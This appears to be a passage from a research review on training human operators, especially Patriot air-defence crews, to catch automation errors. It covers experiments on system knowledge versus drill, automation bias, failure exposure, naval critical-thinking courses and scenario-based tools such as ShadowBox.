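Both groups controlled the panel failures better after eight months than in the first test. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that an interview after the first test had made participants think about those failures. People can learn from being tested, which makes it harder to measure how much they forget.

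The effects of drill lasted better than the Hull results might suggest. After six weeks, the drill group in the Swiss experiment was still faster and more accurate on practised faults than either of the other groups. Burkolter and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment in which drill was the best of three methods for diagnosing familiar faults 9 and 13 weeks after training.

The Hull and Swiss results are compatible because the two groups learned procedures in different ways. Instructors at Hull told people to follow a guide, whereas the Swiss drill group memorised the steps and then repeated them. Only the Swiss method is much like the drill a missile crew would need. None of these experiments compares memorised drill with system knowledge over several months, so it is unclear which would last longer between refresher courses.

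### Noise and extra work

Procedure training had an advantage when people had several things to do. Hockey and colleagues found that the procedure group did better at the less important tasks and that noise impaired its performance less. In the earlier paper, the system group forgot 31% of its oxygen-tank readings during panel failures, compared with 9% in the procedure group, averaged over both tests. Working out a solution probably took attention that the system group needed to remember the readings.

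A third CAMS experiment found a similar drawback to teaching general rules for thinking. *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues, 2008) studied 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. All of them had about four hours of training, mainly in procedures. For 25 minutes of this time, one group learned six general rules, three for diagnosis and three for controlling the system, while the other group learned how space agencies select astronauts.

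A week later, the group that had learned the rules was better at diagnosing faults, but it also reported more fatigue and did worse on the less important tasks. The researchers had chosen to teach rules rather than how the system worked, partly because beginners might find a full course in system knowledge too demanding. The result suggests that even a short lesson in reasoning can improve diagnosis but leave people with less attention for other work.

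In air defence, a less important task, such as listening to the radio, may save an aircraft. An operator trying to work out why a track looks wrong might miss a radio message that identifies it as friendly. A crew can reduce this risk by having one person diagnose the problem while another listens to the radio, but these experiments tested people working alone. The experiments also used noise to cause stress, which is much milder than the fear of being hit by a missile.

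### Theory without practice

None of the CAMS experiments taught theory alone. The system group at Hull practised the same faults as the procedure group, and instructors kept asking its trainees to connect their understanding of the system to what was happening on the screen. The favourable results therefore support explaining the system during practice, but they give little reason to expect much from a classroom course that leaves crews to work out how the theory applies.

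People can also acquire a mental model by operating a system themselves. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes an experiment that Kessel and Wickens published in 1982. One group trained by controlling a system by hand, and another by monitoring it under automatic control. When both groups later monitored the automatic system, the group that had controlled it by hand did better. That group could no longer feel the control stick moving, so the investigators inferred that manual control had taught them to use different information.

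This supports the idea of starting Patriot operators on a less automated system, which Hawley and colleagues had left open. A trainee who had to classify tracks from their speed, height and IFF replies might learn which figures to check when the computer later did the classifying. But the benefit may not carry over, because moving a control stick is a continuous physical task, while classifying aircraft is mostly judgement.

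### From a simulated plant to a missile crew

The biggest difference between these experiments and a supervisor's job is the time available. People in the Swiss experiment took between about four and six minutes to identify a fault, and even the faster people at Hull took a minute and a half. A supervisor may have only 15 seconds. Some of the time in the experiments went on running checks, and experienced operators would be faster than beginners, but the experiments cannot show that understanding helps people who have only seconds.

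The kind of fault also matters. Some CAMS faults were failures of an automatic controller, which resemble automation errors, but the operator could usually see a reading drift and see or hear other signs of trouble. When Patriot mislabels an aircraft, the display may look normal. The participants at Hull also faced six faults in an hour and knew the researchers had planted them. A missile crew might wait months for its first real error, so system knowledge would help only if the crew was still watching for errors.

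The participants were also beginners with a few hours of training, which could make either method look worse than it is. With more practice, the drill group might cover more types of fault, and the system group might learn to use its knowledge faster and make fewer unnecessary interventions. Military crews have months to learn both, so their instructors may not be able to use results from a six-hour course to decide how to divide the time in a much longer one between the two methods.

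A better experiment for air defence could borrow its design from *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985), which used a simulated production process. All four groups received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, and the others also received procedures, principles, or both. With missile crews, this design could show whether system knowledge helps people who have already had plenty of drill, which is what instructors usually have to decide. The researchers would need to give all four groups equal training time, or the group that learned both might do better just because it trained longer.

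## Experiments that expose trainees to failures and surprises

Operators can use their knowledge of the system to catch an automation error only if they are still looking for one, and after hundreds of correct labels they may have stopped. Some psychologists have tried to keep people checking by letting them see the automation fail during training. Others have studied pilots in unexpected emergencies. Both approaches resemble the unbriefed surprises that the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot crews.

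### Why the first error gets through

Suppose an air-defence system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire and five of them are wrong (an invented rate). An operator who checks them all will find an average of one error in every 200 checks. At ten seconds a check, that is about 33 minutes for each error, and the other 199 checks only confirm the system's recommendation. An operator with other things to do will be tempted to check less.

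Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a feedback loop in which each correct recommendation increases the operator's trust in the aid, and the operator then checks it less. Checking less usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. With a more reliable aid, the loop runs longer before the first error, and by then the operator may have almost stopped checking.

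Wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would with no advice. Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments that found this, one by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail, and one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) on a simulated command and control task. In both, correct advice improved performance, but wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific action than when it only described the situation. Some pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

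In automatic mode Patriot goes further than these aids, because it acts unless somebody objects. Somewhat encouragingly, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people whose aid would repair a fault unless they vetoed the repair spent more time checking its diagnosis than people whose aid only gave advice. The veto period had a fixed length, so they could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret. But a Patriot operator's 15-second window is also fixed, and an operator who decides early that the system is right gains little by looking away.

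*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a paper on cockpit warnings of nearby aircraft, suggests that people may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability is below about 75% and they would do better without it. Patriot's overall accuracy is probably far above that level, but many of its missile labels could still be wrong, as in the earlier example based on the 2003 war.

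Experience gives limited protection against overreliance on automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that both novices and experts monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. It concluded that simple practice does not correct this, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

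The review's conclusion is about whether training can prevent a bias altogether, which is a very high standard. A course that halved the number of missed errors would fall short of that standard but still be well worth having.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology added a computer aid to a version of CAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system from the Hull and Swiss experiments. When a fault occurs, the aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists what to do about it. The operator can check the aid against the raw readings, but has to click on each reading, which then appears for ten seconds. The researchers used the clicks to record which readings each person had looked at.

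Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students first practised finding faults without a diagnostic aid. The researchers then introduced the aid, warned all the students that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and an experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had detected.

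The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
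| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Most of the students who had seen the aid fail caught the first fault it missed, but most of those who had only been warned did not. The two groups caught the second at almost the same rate, presumably because the warned students had learned the same lesson from the first. An air-defence crew cannot safely learn this way, because its first error may destroy an aircraft.

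The training made no difference to whether students caught the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had checked the aid's diagnoses of the first nine faults against an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong advice. Seeing the aid miss faults had made students watch more closely while it was silent, but it had not made them check its diagnoses.

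In an earlier experiment, from 2006, the same group had the aid give wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Trainees checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings while the aid reported no faults. A further experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, confirmed that experiencing failures in training improves checking, although it may not remove the problem completely.

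These are small experiments, but a larger one in 2016 had similar results. The researchers trained 45 people in three groups for three and a half hours. One group's aid was fully reliable, another's sometimes missed faults, and the third's sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. A week later everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups began the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but those differences disappeared during the test.

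If Patriot operators learn the same way, exercises with jets mislabelled as missiles will teach them to check missile labels, but may do little to prepare them for an IFF failure that raises no alarm or a real missile the system has classified as harmless. Bahner and colleagues recommend showing trainees a failure of every automated function, though trainers can do this only for failures they know about. The results also give some support to Hawley and colleagues' warning that a rehearsed fault can become just another drill.

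Such narrow learning has an advantage, though. The students who had seen the aid miss faults did not become suspicious of everything it did. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because an operator should be able to distrust one function of a system and still rely on another.

### Checking without seeing

In 2012 Manzey and colleagues reported a bigger test of wrong diagnoses, with 88 engineering students. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students (5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20%) who had seen no earlier failure.

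The length of the correct run made no significant difference, but even the longer run lasted only about two hours, while a missile crew may work with a reliable system for months.

One early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen it fail early checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking as it returned. A weapon crew needs much the same combination of trust and checking, since it has to act on the system's output without delay and still look for signs that the output is wrong. The early and late failures were both wrong diagnoses, so the experiment does not show whether an early failure would prepare people for a different kind of error.

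Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had not checked everything they should have, but the other five had looked at every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked the students what the readings had been. Four of those five could not recall them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it.

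Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had found signs of it in an earlier experiment with 56 students, in which 11 of the 18 who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked all the necessary readings. Those who caught the error had spent longer on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis. Something similar may have happened on the Vincennes when its crew misreported the airliner's altitude.

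A drilled check can presumably fail in this way too. An operator who has looked at speed, height and IFF thousands of times may glance at all three without taking them in. One remedy would be a drill in which the operator says each figure aloud and whether it fits the label, so that an instructor can hear whether the operator has understood it. The Berlin experiments did not test this, and speaking would take some of the 15 seconds.

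### Pilots and unexpected emergencies

The students in Berlin were beginners, but airline pilots have years of experience and regularly practise for emergencies. In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies occurred as they had practised them. When the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

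The same pilots faced the same kinds of emergency, so ignorance of the correct response cannot explain the difference. Geven, an airline pilot, thought that routine training had left out the skill of recognising an emergency in its various forms. In the terms used for Patriot crews, the pilots could have been certified on the practised versions without being fully qualified. The experiment tested only one kind of training, so it exposed a weakness in predictable drills but did not show that another course would have removed it.

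A 2018 experiment in the Netherlands compared two courses. The researchers trained 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type that most of them did not normally fly. Both groups flew 14 practice runs with a failed engine or rudder and spent about half an hour at the controls. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and practised each failure in a block of nearly identical runs. The first time the other ten met each failure, they knew only that something would go wrong. Their runs also mixed the failures and varied the wind, the timing and the side affected.

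The variable group took longer to identify some of the failures during practice. The main test then combined the two failures in a way neither group had practised. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Unequal thrust turns and rolls an aircraft, and the controls that counter it become weaker as the aircraft slows. A pilot who slows for a normal landing and then adds power on the good engine can therefore lose control.

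Nine of the ten pilots in the variable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group, where four others lost control in flight. This is a very large difference for half an hour of training, and the researchers found no sign that the variable group had better manual flying skills beforehand.

The variable group handled the failures better in this test, keeping a better balance of power and speed, but it did not identify them significantly faster. The test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last, and its size is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots.

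The researchers included another surprise as a control, which is closer to a weapon supervisor's problem. From take-off, the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed. Pilots could discover this by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, its rate of climb and how the controls responded, much as an operator can compare a missile label with a track's speed and height. The variable group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

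So varied practice helped the pilots when familiar failures occurred in a new combination, but there is no good evidence that it helped them with a false instrument reading, which they had not met before. Both groups took around two minutes to find the false reading, and a Patriot operator has only about an eighth of that time to use the veto. But the pilots were flying an unfamiliar aircraft, and a Patriot operator should know the display much better.

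Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that airlines cannot simply extend their checklists to cover every surprise. Their later review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, was funded by the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration. They accept that "if this happens, do that" checklists have been useful, but argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to list. They also expect surprises to become rarer and more individual as automation improves, which would make an event practiced in training less likely to occur in service. They propose training flexible problem-solving, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to train and measure.

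### Training that encourages mistakes

A different method, which psychologists call error management training, gives trainees little guidance and lets them make mistakes as they explore a task. Instructors tell them that errors are a useful part of learning. Hatano and Inagaki's speculation about harmless mistakes and Hawley and colleagues' wish to let trainees fail both suggest this kind of training.

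In 2008, Keith and Frese combined the results of 24 studies of this method. On average, people trained this way performed 0.44 standard deviations better than people who had learned in other ways, so the average trainee would outperform about 67% of the comparison group. The benefit appeared after training rather than during it. It was largest for new tasks that required a different solution from the ones in training. On those tasks the difference was 0.80 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 79% of the comparison group.

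This is the best evidence that making mistakes in training can help people adapt, but it concerns the learners' own mistakes. Catching a machine's mistake is a different skill. People facing a new task usually know they have no answer yet, whereas a supervisor with a mislabelled track already has an answer on the screen and must suspect it is wrong before skill at solving new problems can help.

### The cost of suspicion

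The Berlin figures count how often people missed the aid's errors. A crew that has seen many errors in training could do well on that measure simply by rejecting more of what the system recommends. To see what this might cost, suppose again that five of 1,000 recommendations to fire are wrong, and that a crew rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 wrong recommendations rejected

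995 × 0.05 ≈ 50 right recommendations rejected

4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8% of rejections correct

The crew would let through about 11 real threats for every friendly aircraft it saved, even though each rate looks respectable on its own. Nearly all the recommendations are right, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them lets many threats through.

Rejecting a true warning can be fatal. If the track in the Tornado case had been a real missile and the Patriot crew had rejected the label, they might have realised their mistake too late to intercept it. A ballistic missile would threaten people elsewhere, who have no say in the decision. Some of the 50 rejections would do no harm, since another battery might fire or the missile might miss, but no commander could rely on that.

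A crew can catch more errors either by becoming more distrustful or by getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The table below compares four invented crews that each receive the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Crew | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 5) | Right recommendations rejected (of 995) | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | – |
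| The crew in the example | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| More distrustful | 4.85 | 149 | 3% |
| Better at telling them apart | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |

The distrustful crew rejects 97% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. Compared with the crew in the example, it catches about a third of an error more but lets through 99 more real threats. The last crew rejects 90% of wrong recommendations but only 0.5% of right ones.

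Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, measures this ability to discriminate separately from the tendency to reject:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of right recommendations rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The crew in the example scores 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. The distrustful crew also scores about 2.9, because it is no better at recognising an error and only needs less doubt to reject a recommendation. The last crew scores about 3.9, because it has learned to notice something that separates a mislabelled jet from a real missile.

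How suspicious a crew should be depends on the war. In the example based on 2003, about 31% of missile labels were wrong. At that rate, out of 1,000 recommendations, the crew that rejects 90% of wrong ones and 5% of right ones would stop 279 wrong engagements and 35 right ones, so 89% of its rejections would be correct. A crew can hardly work out how suspicious to be from inside its station, but a commander can tell it at the start of a watch how many friendly aircraft are flying and how many missiles to expect.

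Failure training could easily make trainees distrust the aid in general instead of teaching them to recognise when it is wrong. In the Berlin experiment on missed faults, the aid failed on two of ten training faults, which is 40 times the error rate in the invented example. Research on alarms suggests that false alarms mainly make people slower to act on a warning, while missed threats mainly make them less willing to relax when there is no warning, although psychologists dispute how separate the two effects are. A jet mislabelled as a missile is a false alarm, so a simulator that shows crews many such errors might teach them to hesitate over real missiles.

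Trainers could reduce this danger by including real missiles that look slightly wrong, for example because of a noisy height reading, and friendly jets that look like missiles. Crews would then have to learn which differences matter, and they would find out afterwards when they had rejected a real missile. The scoring would have to count these rejections as well as missed errors. An instructor who counted only missed errors would rank the distrustful crew first of the four, even though it had let 149 missiles through.

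## Trials of decision training with air-defence and naval officers

The U.S. armed forces have also tested decision training on their officers and soldiers, who judged tracks on a radar display instead of running a simulated spacecraft. Much of this work came from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research programme that the Navy started after the Vincennes shootdown and ran for about nine years in the 1990s.

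### The Navy programme

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, trace the programme to two incidents. The captain of the Vincennes fired when he should have held back. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had judged an approaching Iraqi aircraft to be no threat, and its missiles killed dozens of his crew. The programme had to prepare officers for both mistakes, so it could not simply train them to be slower to shoot.

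*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes several training methods that the Navy's researchers tried. One was close to drill: crews practised basic skills until these took little attention, which left more for decisions. Another gave officers many example situations so that they could later recognise a similar one and respond without deliberating. A third trained teams to get information to the person who needed it. Cohen's group worked on a fourth, which taught officers to question their first reading of a situation.

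Entin and Serfaty reported in 1999 that teams trained to change how they coordinated as pressure rose did significantly better in simulated battles than before the training, and better than a control group. This result covers the team's overall performance and does not separate out how many errors the teams caught. One practice that came out of this work is for the leader to give regular short updates on the situation, so that others know what information to volunteer without being asked.

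According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from its research that situation awareness is the main influence on the quality of decisions in battle and depends on deep technical and tactical expertise. Better displays cannot make up for a lack of that expertise. This broad conclusion favours system knowledge, but it came from a long research programme and no single trial established it.

Teamwork training may also substitute for keeping the same people together, as it did for the Army aircrews that Grubb and colleagues studied in 1995. This is plausible if a fixed crew's main advantage is that its members know what to expect of one another. Strangers who have all learned to cross-check aloud, and to repeat a warning until someone answers, have some of the same advantage. On the Gettysburg, those habits might have mattered more than how long the crew had known one another.

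The study is more than 30 years old, and aircrews fly their own aircraft rather than supervise an automated weapon. A well-coordinated crew can also agree on a wrong label.

### A drill for questioning the first answer

To design their course, Cohen and colleagues analysed nine real incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact whose intentions they did not know. They compared how more and less experienced officers had dealt with such cases. Junior officers noticed a fast aircraft heading for the ship as quickly as senior ones. They also knew the airline corridors and the usual patrol routes, and could tell when an aircraft was not following them. But senior officers were quicker to see that the same aircraft's behaviour did not quite fit an attack either.

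The course teaches this second habit as a four-step cycle that the researchers call STEP (story, test, evaluate and plan). The officer first takes the current assessment seriously and builds a story around it. If the assessment is that an aircraft is attacking, the story explains why its country would want to attack, why it would choose this ship and this type of aircraft, and how the pilot found the target. Less experienced officers tended to consider only the track's speed, height, range and heading.

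Next, the officer tests the story against what the crew has observed. Something usually fails to fit, and the officer tries to explain it without giving up the assessment. The officer then evaluates the story by considering how many unlikely assumptions it now needs. If there are too many, the officer builds a different story. Finally, the officer plans for the possibility that the favoured story is wrong.

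Instructors teach the testing step with an imaginary, infallible crystal ball, which says that the officer's conclusion is false even though all the evidence is real. The officer has to explain how that could be. The crystal ball then rules out that explanation, and the officer has to give another. After about half an hour of practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without prompting.

In one of the real incidents, an aircraft flew low and slowly towards an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF queries. Everything except the slow speed suggested an attack, so the officer in charge of air defence tried to think of a reason an attacker would fly slowly.

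The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but then he would have weaved about, and his track was straight. Someone on shore might have told him where the ship was, but he was not heading directly for it. He might be searching by radar, but the cruiser should have detected the signals. The only remaining explanation was that he meant to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. The officer held fire and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The aircraft's transponder came on at once and gave a friendly reply. The officer already knew that friendly pilots sometimes switched off their transponders near hostile territory and forgot to switch them on again.

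Cohen and colleagues also teach officers when to stop deliberating. An officer should act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual. Senior officers were better at finding out how much time they had. Junior officers tended to stop deliberating as soon as the ship came within the textbook range of the enemy's weapons, while senior officers asked at what range this enemy had fired in the past and what the pilot would have to do before firing.

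This training may be a middle way between drill and teaching how the system works. Officers practise the same few questions until they come to mind easily, but they have to answer from what they know about the aircraft, the enemy and their own equipment. In Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, they would reach a first answer by recognition and then use the routine to check it. An officer who did not know that a pilot can forget to turn on a transponder would get much less out of the crystal ball.

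A Patriot operator with 15 seconds to veto a launch has no time for the full cycle. The rule about acting at once also doesn't suit automatic mode well, because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. But a crew could do much of the thinking beforehand. At the start of a watch, an instructor could tell the crew that the next missile label will be wrong and ask how that might happen. They might suggest a diving jet, a false target or a noisy height reading. The crew could then find a check for each answer and drill the checks that take only a few seconds.

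### The trials at Newport and Monterey

Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, 40 naval officers took a 90-minute version, and 20 others spent the time on a lecture about problem solving and a discussion of their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, 35 officers took a four-hour version with practice on a simulator. Only about half of these officers were from the Navy, and this trial had no control group. Officers in both trials had served for nine and a half years on average.

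All the officers worked through one simulated air-defence scenario before the course and another after it. The simulation stopped three times in each scenario, and the officers answered written questions about particular tracks: what they thought the aircraft intended, what evidence went against that view, and how they could explain that evidence. The table gives averages for each stop. Its two columns come from different groups, so they are not directly comparable.

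| Measure | Newport: control group / trained group | Monterey: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence noticed | 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Possible intentions considered | 3.3 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert, in the scenario where training had an effect | 43% / 77% | 60% / 81% |

The gains in conflicting evidence are statistically significant in both trials, but the gain in possible intentions is significant only at Monterey, where the course was longer. The share of the officers' arguments there that relied on the movement of the track fell from 61% before the course to 51% after it. An expert who did not know which answers came from trained officers rated the arguments as equally good before and after, so the officers had not simply added weaker arguments.

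Agreement with the expert matters most, but the evidence that it improved is much weaker. In each trial, agreement rose in one scenario and did not change in the other. In the Monterey trial, the rise was statistically significant at only the first of the three stops. The expert was a single retired naval officer, who had also designed the scenarios.

The kind of scenario also matters. In the Newport scenario where training helped, an aircraft approaching the ship might have been taking part in a rescue or using it as cover for an attack. The control group judged the aircraft hostile more often than the trained officers did. Trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help with the rescue, although this difference could be due to chance. A course that only made officers less ready to see an attack would also have scored well in this scenario. Agreement did not fall in the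 other scenario, which is somewhat reassuring, but two scenarios are too few to distinguish better judgement from a greater reluctance to see an attack.

Learning to doubt their conclusions did not seem to make officers more hesitant or less confident. At Monterey and Newport, the gap between officers' confidence in their first and second choices stayed the same or grew slightly. In an experiment with Army officers, described in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues similarly found that the training neither reduced confidence nor made the officers oversensitive to new information.

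These trials did not test whether officers catch a computer's mistakes. Nearly every track in the naval scenarios appeared on the display as unknown, so there was no wrong label to reject. The officers answered questions while the simulation was paused, and they could not fire, send an IFF query or manoeuvre the ship. The questions also asked them for conflicting evidence, which on watch they would have to think to look for themselves, under time pressure. The final test came at the end of the same day at Newport and within two weeks at Monterey, and nobody studied how the officers later performed at sea.

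Cohen and colleagues mention one version of the course that was closer to the task of supervising automated weapons. It was part of a programme to develop a computer assistant for helicopter pilots, and it taught users to keep track of how reliable the assistant's conclusions were. It also taught them to decide how closely to check the assistant based on how far they trusted it, what was at stake and how much time they had. The 1998 account includes no trial results for this version.

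### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues later designed a course for Patriot crews, in work that ran from 2014 to 2016. They wanted to give new tactical control officers and assistants some of the judgement that experts acquire over a career.

They started by watching two rounds of certification for battalions that were about to deploy. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, and the people running the simulation could add a surprise at short notice. Even so, apart from choosing what to do first, the crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day. If a crew did badly, the trainers reran the same battle or a very similar one, and the crew tended to repeat the steps it already knew.

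The researchers then asked 26 experts at the Army's air-defence school which situations had forced them to think, and drew up nine types of situation from their answers. These include a track that the system has classified wrongly, a fault that leaves the battery weakened but able to fight, and an attack that mixes aircraft with several kinds of missile.

The trainer built around these situations runs on a laptop. To avoid using secret information, the researchers set it in a fictional war in the southeastern United States, with enemy weapons mostly from the Cold War. Trainees look at a series of still radar pictures and a page of facts about the mission, the enemy, the surroundings, their own equipment and the time available. They choose what to do, or rank several actions, and mark which facts influenced them. In the early modules, trainees hear the experts' reasoning soon after each decision.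 In the last three of the five modules, they make several decisions before learning from how the battle develops that they have chosen badly.

A panel of four experts discussed every problem until they agreed on an answer, and the trainer scores rankings by their distance from it:

score = sum of (trainee's rank − experts' rank)²

A lower score means closer agreement with the experts. An option left out of someone's top three counts as fourth. In an example with five options, the worst possible score is 26. A trainee who agrees with the experts on the first two actions but picks a different third scores 2, about 8% of the worst score, and the trainer reports any result under 20% as "similar" to the experts. The formula does not weight actions by harm, so choosing to fire on a friendly jet as the third action adds no more to the score than a harmless choice would.

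Twenty soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg, 16 enlisted Patriot operators and four warrant officers, tried out the trainer. None were lieutenants, although lieutenants often serve as tactical control officers. The modules took them two hours and 13 minutes on average. Their scores fell from 76% in the first module to between 42% and 53% in the last three, but the modules were also getting harder, so the drop doesn't show whether the soldiers were learning.

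The evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' own ratings of 11 skills. After the course, they rated each skill as it had been before the course and as it was now. Ratings for six skills rose by a statistically significant amount, mostly skills in setting priorities and anticipating the enemy. The average rating for dealing with wrongly classified tracks rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 7, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

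People who have just finished a two-hour course may well believe that it helped, but Graves and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether theirs had improved anyone's decisions in operations. They had no control group and no later test, and they had deliberately prioritised sound decisions over speed. The trial included misclassified tracks, but the published results do not separately score how well soldiers caught them. The trial therefore shows that soldiers will use such a trainer and find it demanding, which is useful to know before funding a larger test.

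Some soldiers also disputed the experts' answers, in a few cases because their own battery's procedures differed. Two became visibly frustrated, notably over a swarm of attack drones that the experts had considered much more urgent than the soldiers had. The researchers suggested that an instructor could turn such disagreements into useful discussion, and one soldier proposed pairing new assistants with experienced ones. A trainee with a partner would at least have to defend a choice aloud.

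### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, had devised a similar method in 2008 to prepare firefighters for rare events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how it works. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options (actions, goals or cues to watch) and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts, who need not be present, ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts noticed that they missed.

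In Hintze's own trial, 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who saw the experts' answers scored 86.9 for how closely their rankings matched the experts', and the 15 who did not scored 73.6. He did not adjust for the groups' initial performance.

Klein and Borders then tested the method on 59 Marines, without an instructor to lead discussion. The Marines' task was to deal with civilians abroad without turning them into enemies. Over three hours and four scenarios, Marines who saw the experts' answers went from choosing the experts' first option 46% of the time to 59%. Those who did the same scenarios without seeing the answers ended at 44%. The researchers call the first change a 28% improvement. Each scenario had three or four decisions, so the gain is about one more match with the experts for every two scenarios.

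In a second trial, 30 young Army officers worked through the scenarios on tablets, taking 47 minutes on average. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%, but this time there was no comparison group working without the experts' answers. A third of these officers, and eight of the 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers, agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning.

Neither military trial involved a machine that could be wrong or scored the speed of decisions, and both measured the result in the same session as the training. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know how closer agreement with experts affects performance on the job.

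The value of scoring trainees by their agreement with experts also depends on which experts are chosen. Klein and Borders began with eight and dropped five whose answers did not reflect the approach the course was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. That is reasonable if the Marine Corps has already decided on the approach, but nobody has settled how much trainees should doubt an automated system. Patriot veterans who trusted the system would teach trainees to accept its labels, while sceptics would teach them to reject too many. Trainers could avoid this by scoring trainees on recorded tracks whose true identity is known. The experts' written reasons would still be valuable, because trainees could learn from them which figure on the screen revealed the error.

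### Teaching people how an AI system fails

Some of the same researchers have adapted these ideas for users of artificial intelligence. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a short version of ShadowBox to find out what people think a system is doing. The user reads an explanation of how something works, such as a car's cruise control, lists what is good and bad about the explanation, and compares the list with an expert's. The comparison is meant to reveal gaps in the user's mental model without a long interview.

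Klein's company, ShadowBox, announced a set of tools for this in *AIQ* (2021). Its later description, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes a four-box grid: how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work, and how its users get confused. For Patriot, the entries might be that the software classifies tracks partly by speed and height, that a descending jet can therefore look like a missile, that the crew should check the operating mode before readying a launcher, and that operators may take a missing IFF reply as proof that an aircraft is hostile.

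ShadowBox also writes what it calls a cognitive tutorial, which is longer than an instruction manual and shorter than a course. The tutorial covers the system's limits, the mistakes users are likely to make and the workarounds experts have found. The company has used one for machine translation software, which many people can run without knowing why it makes mistakes. Linja's doctoral dissertation, *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), presents a tutorial method for users of machine-learning systems.

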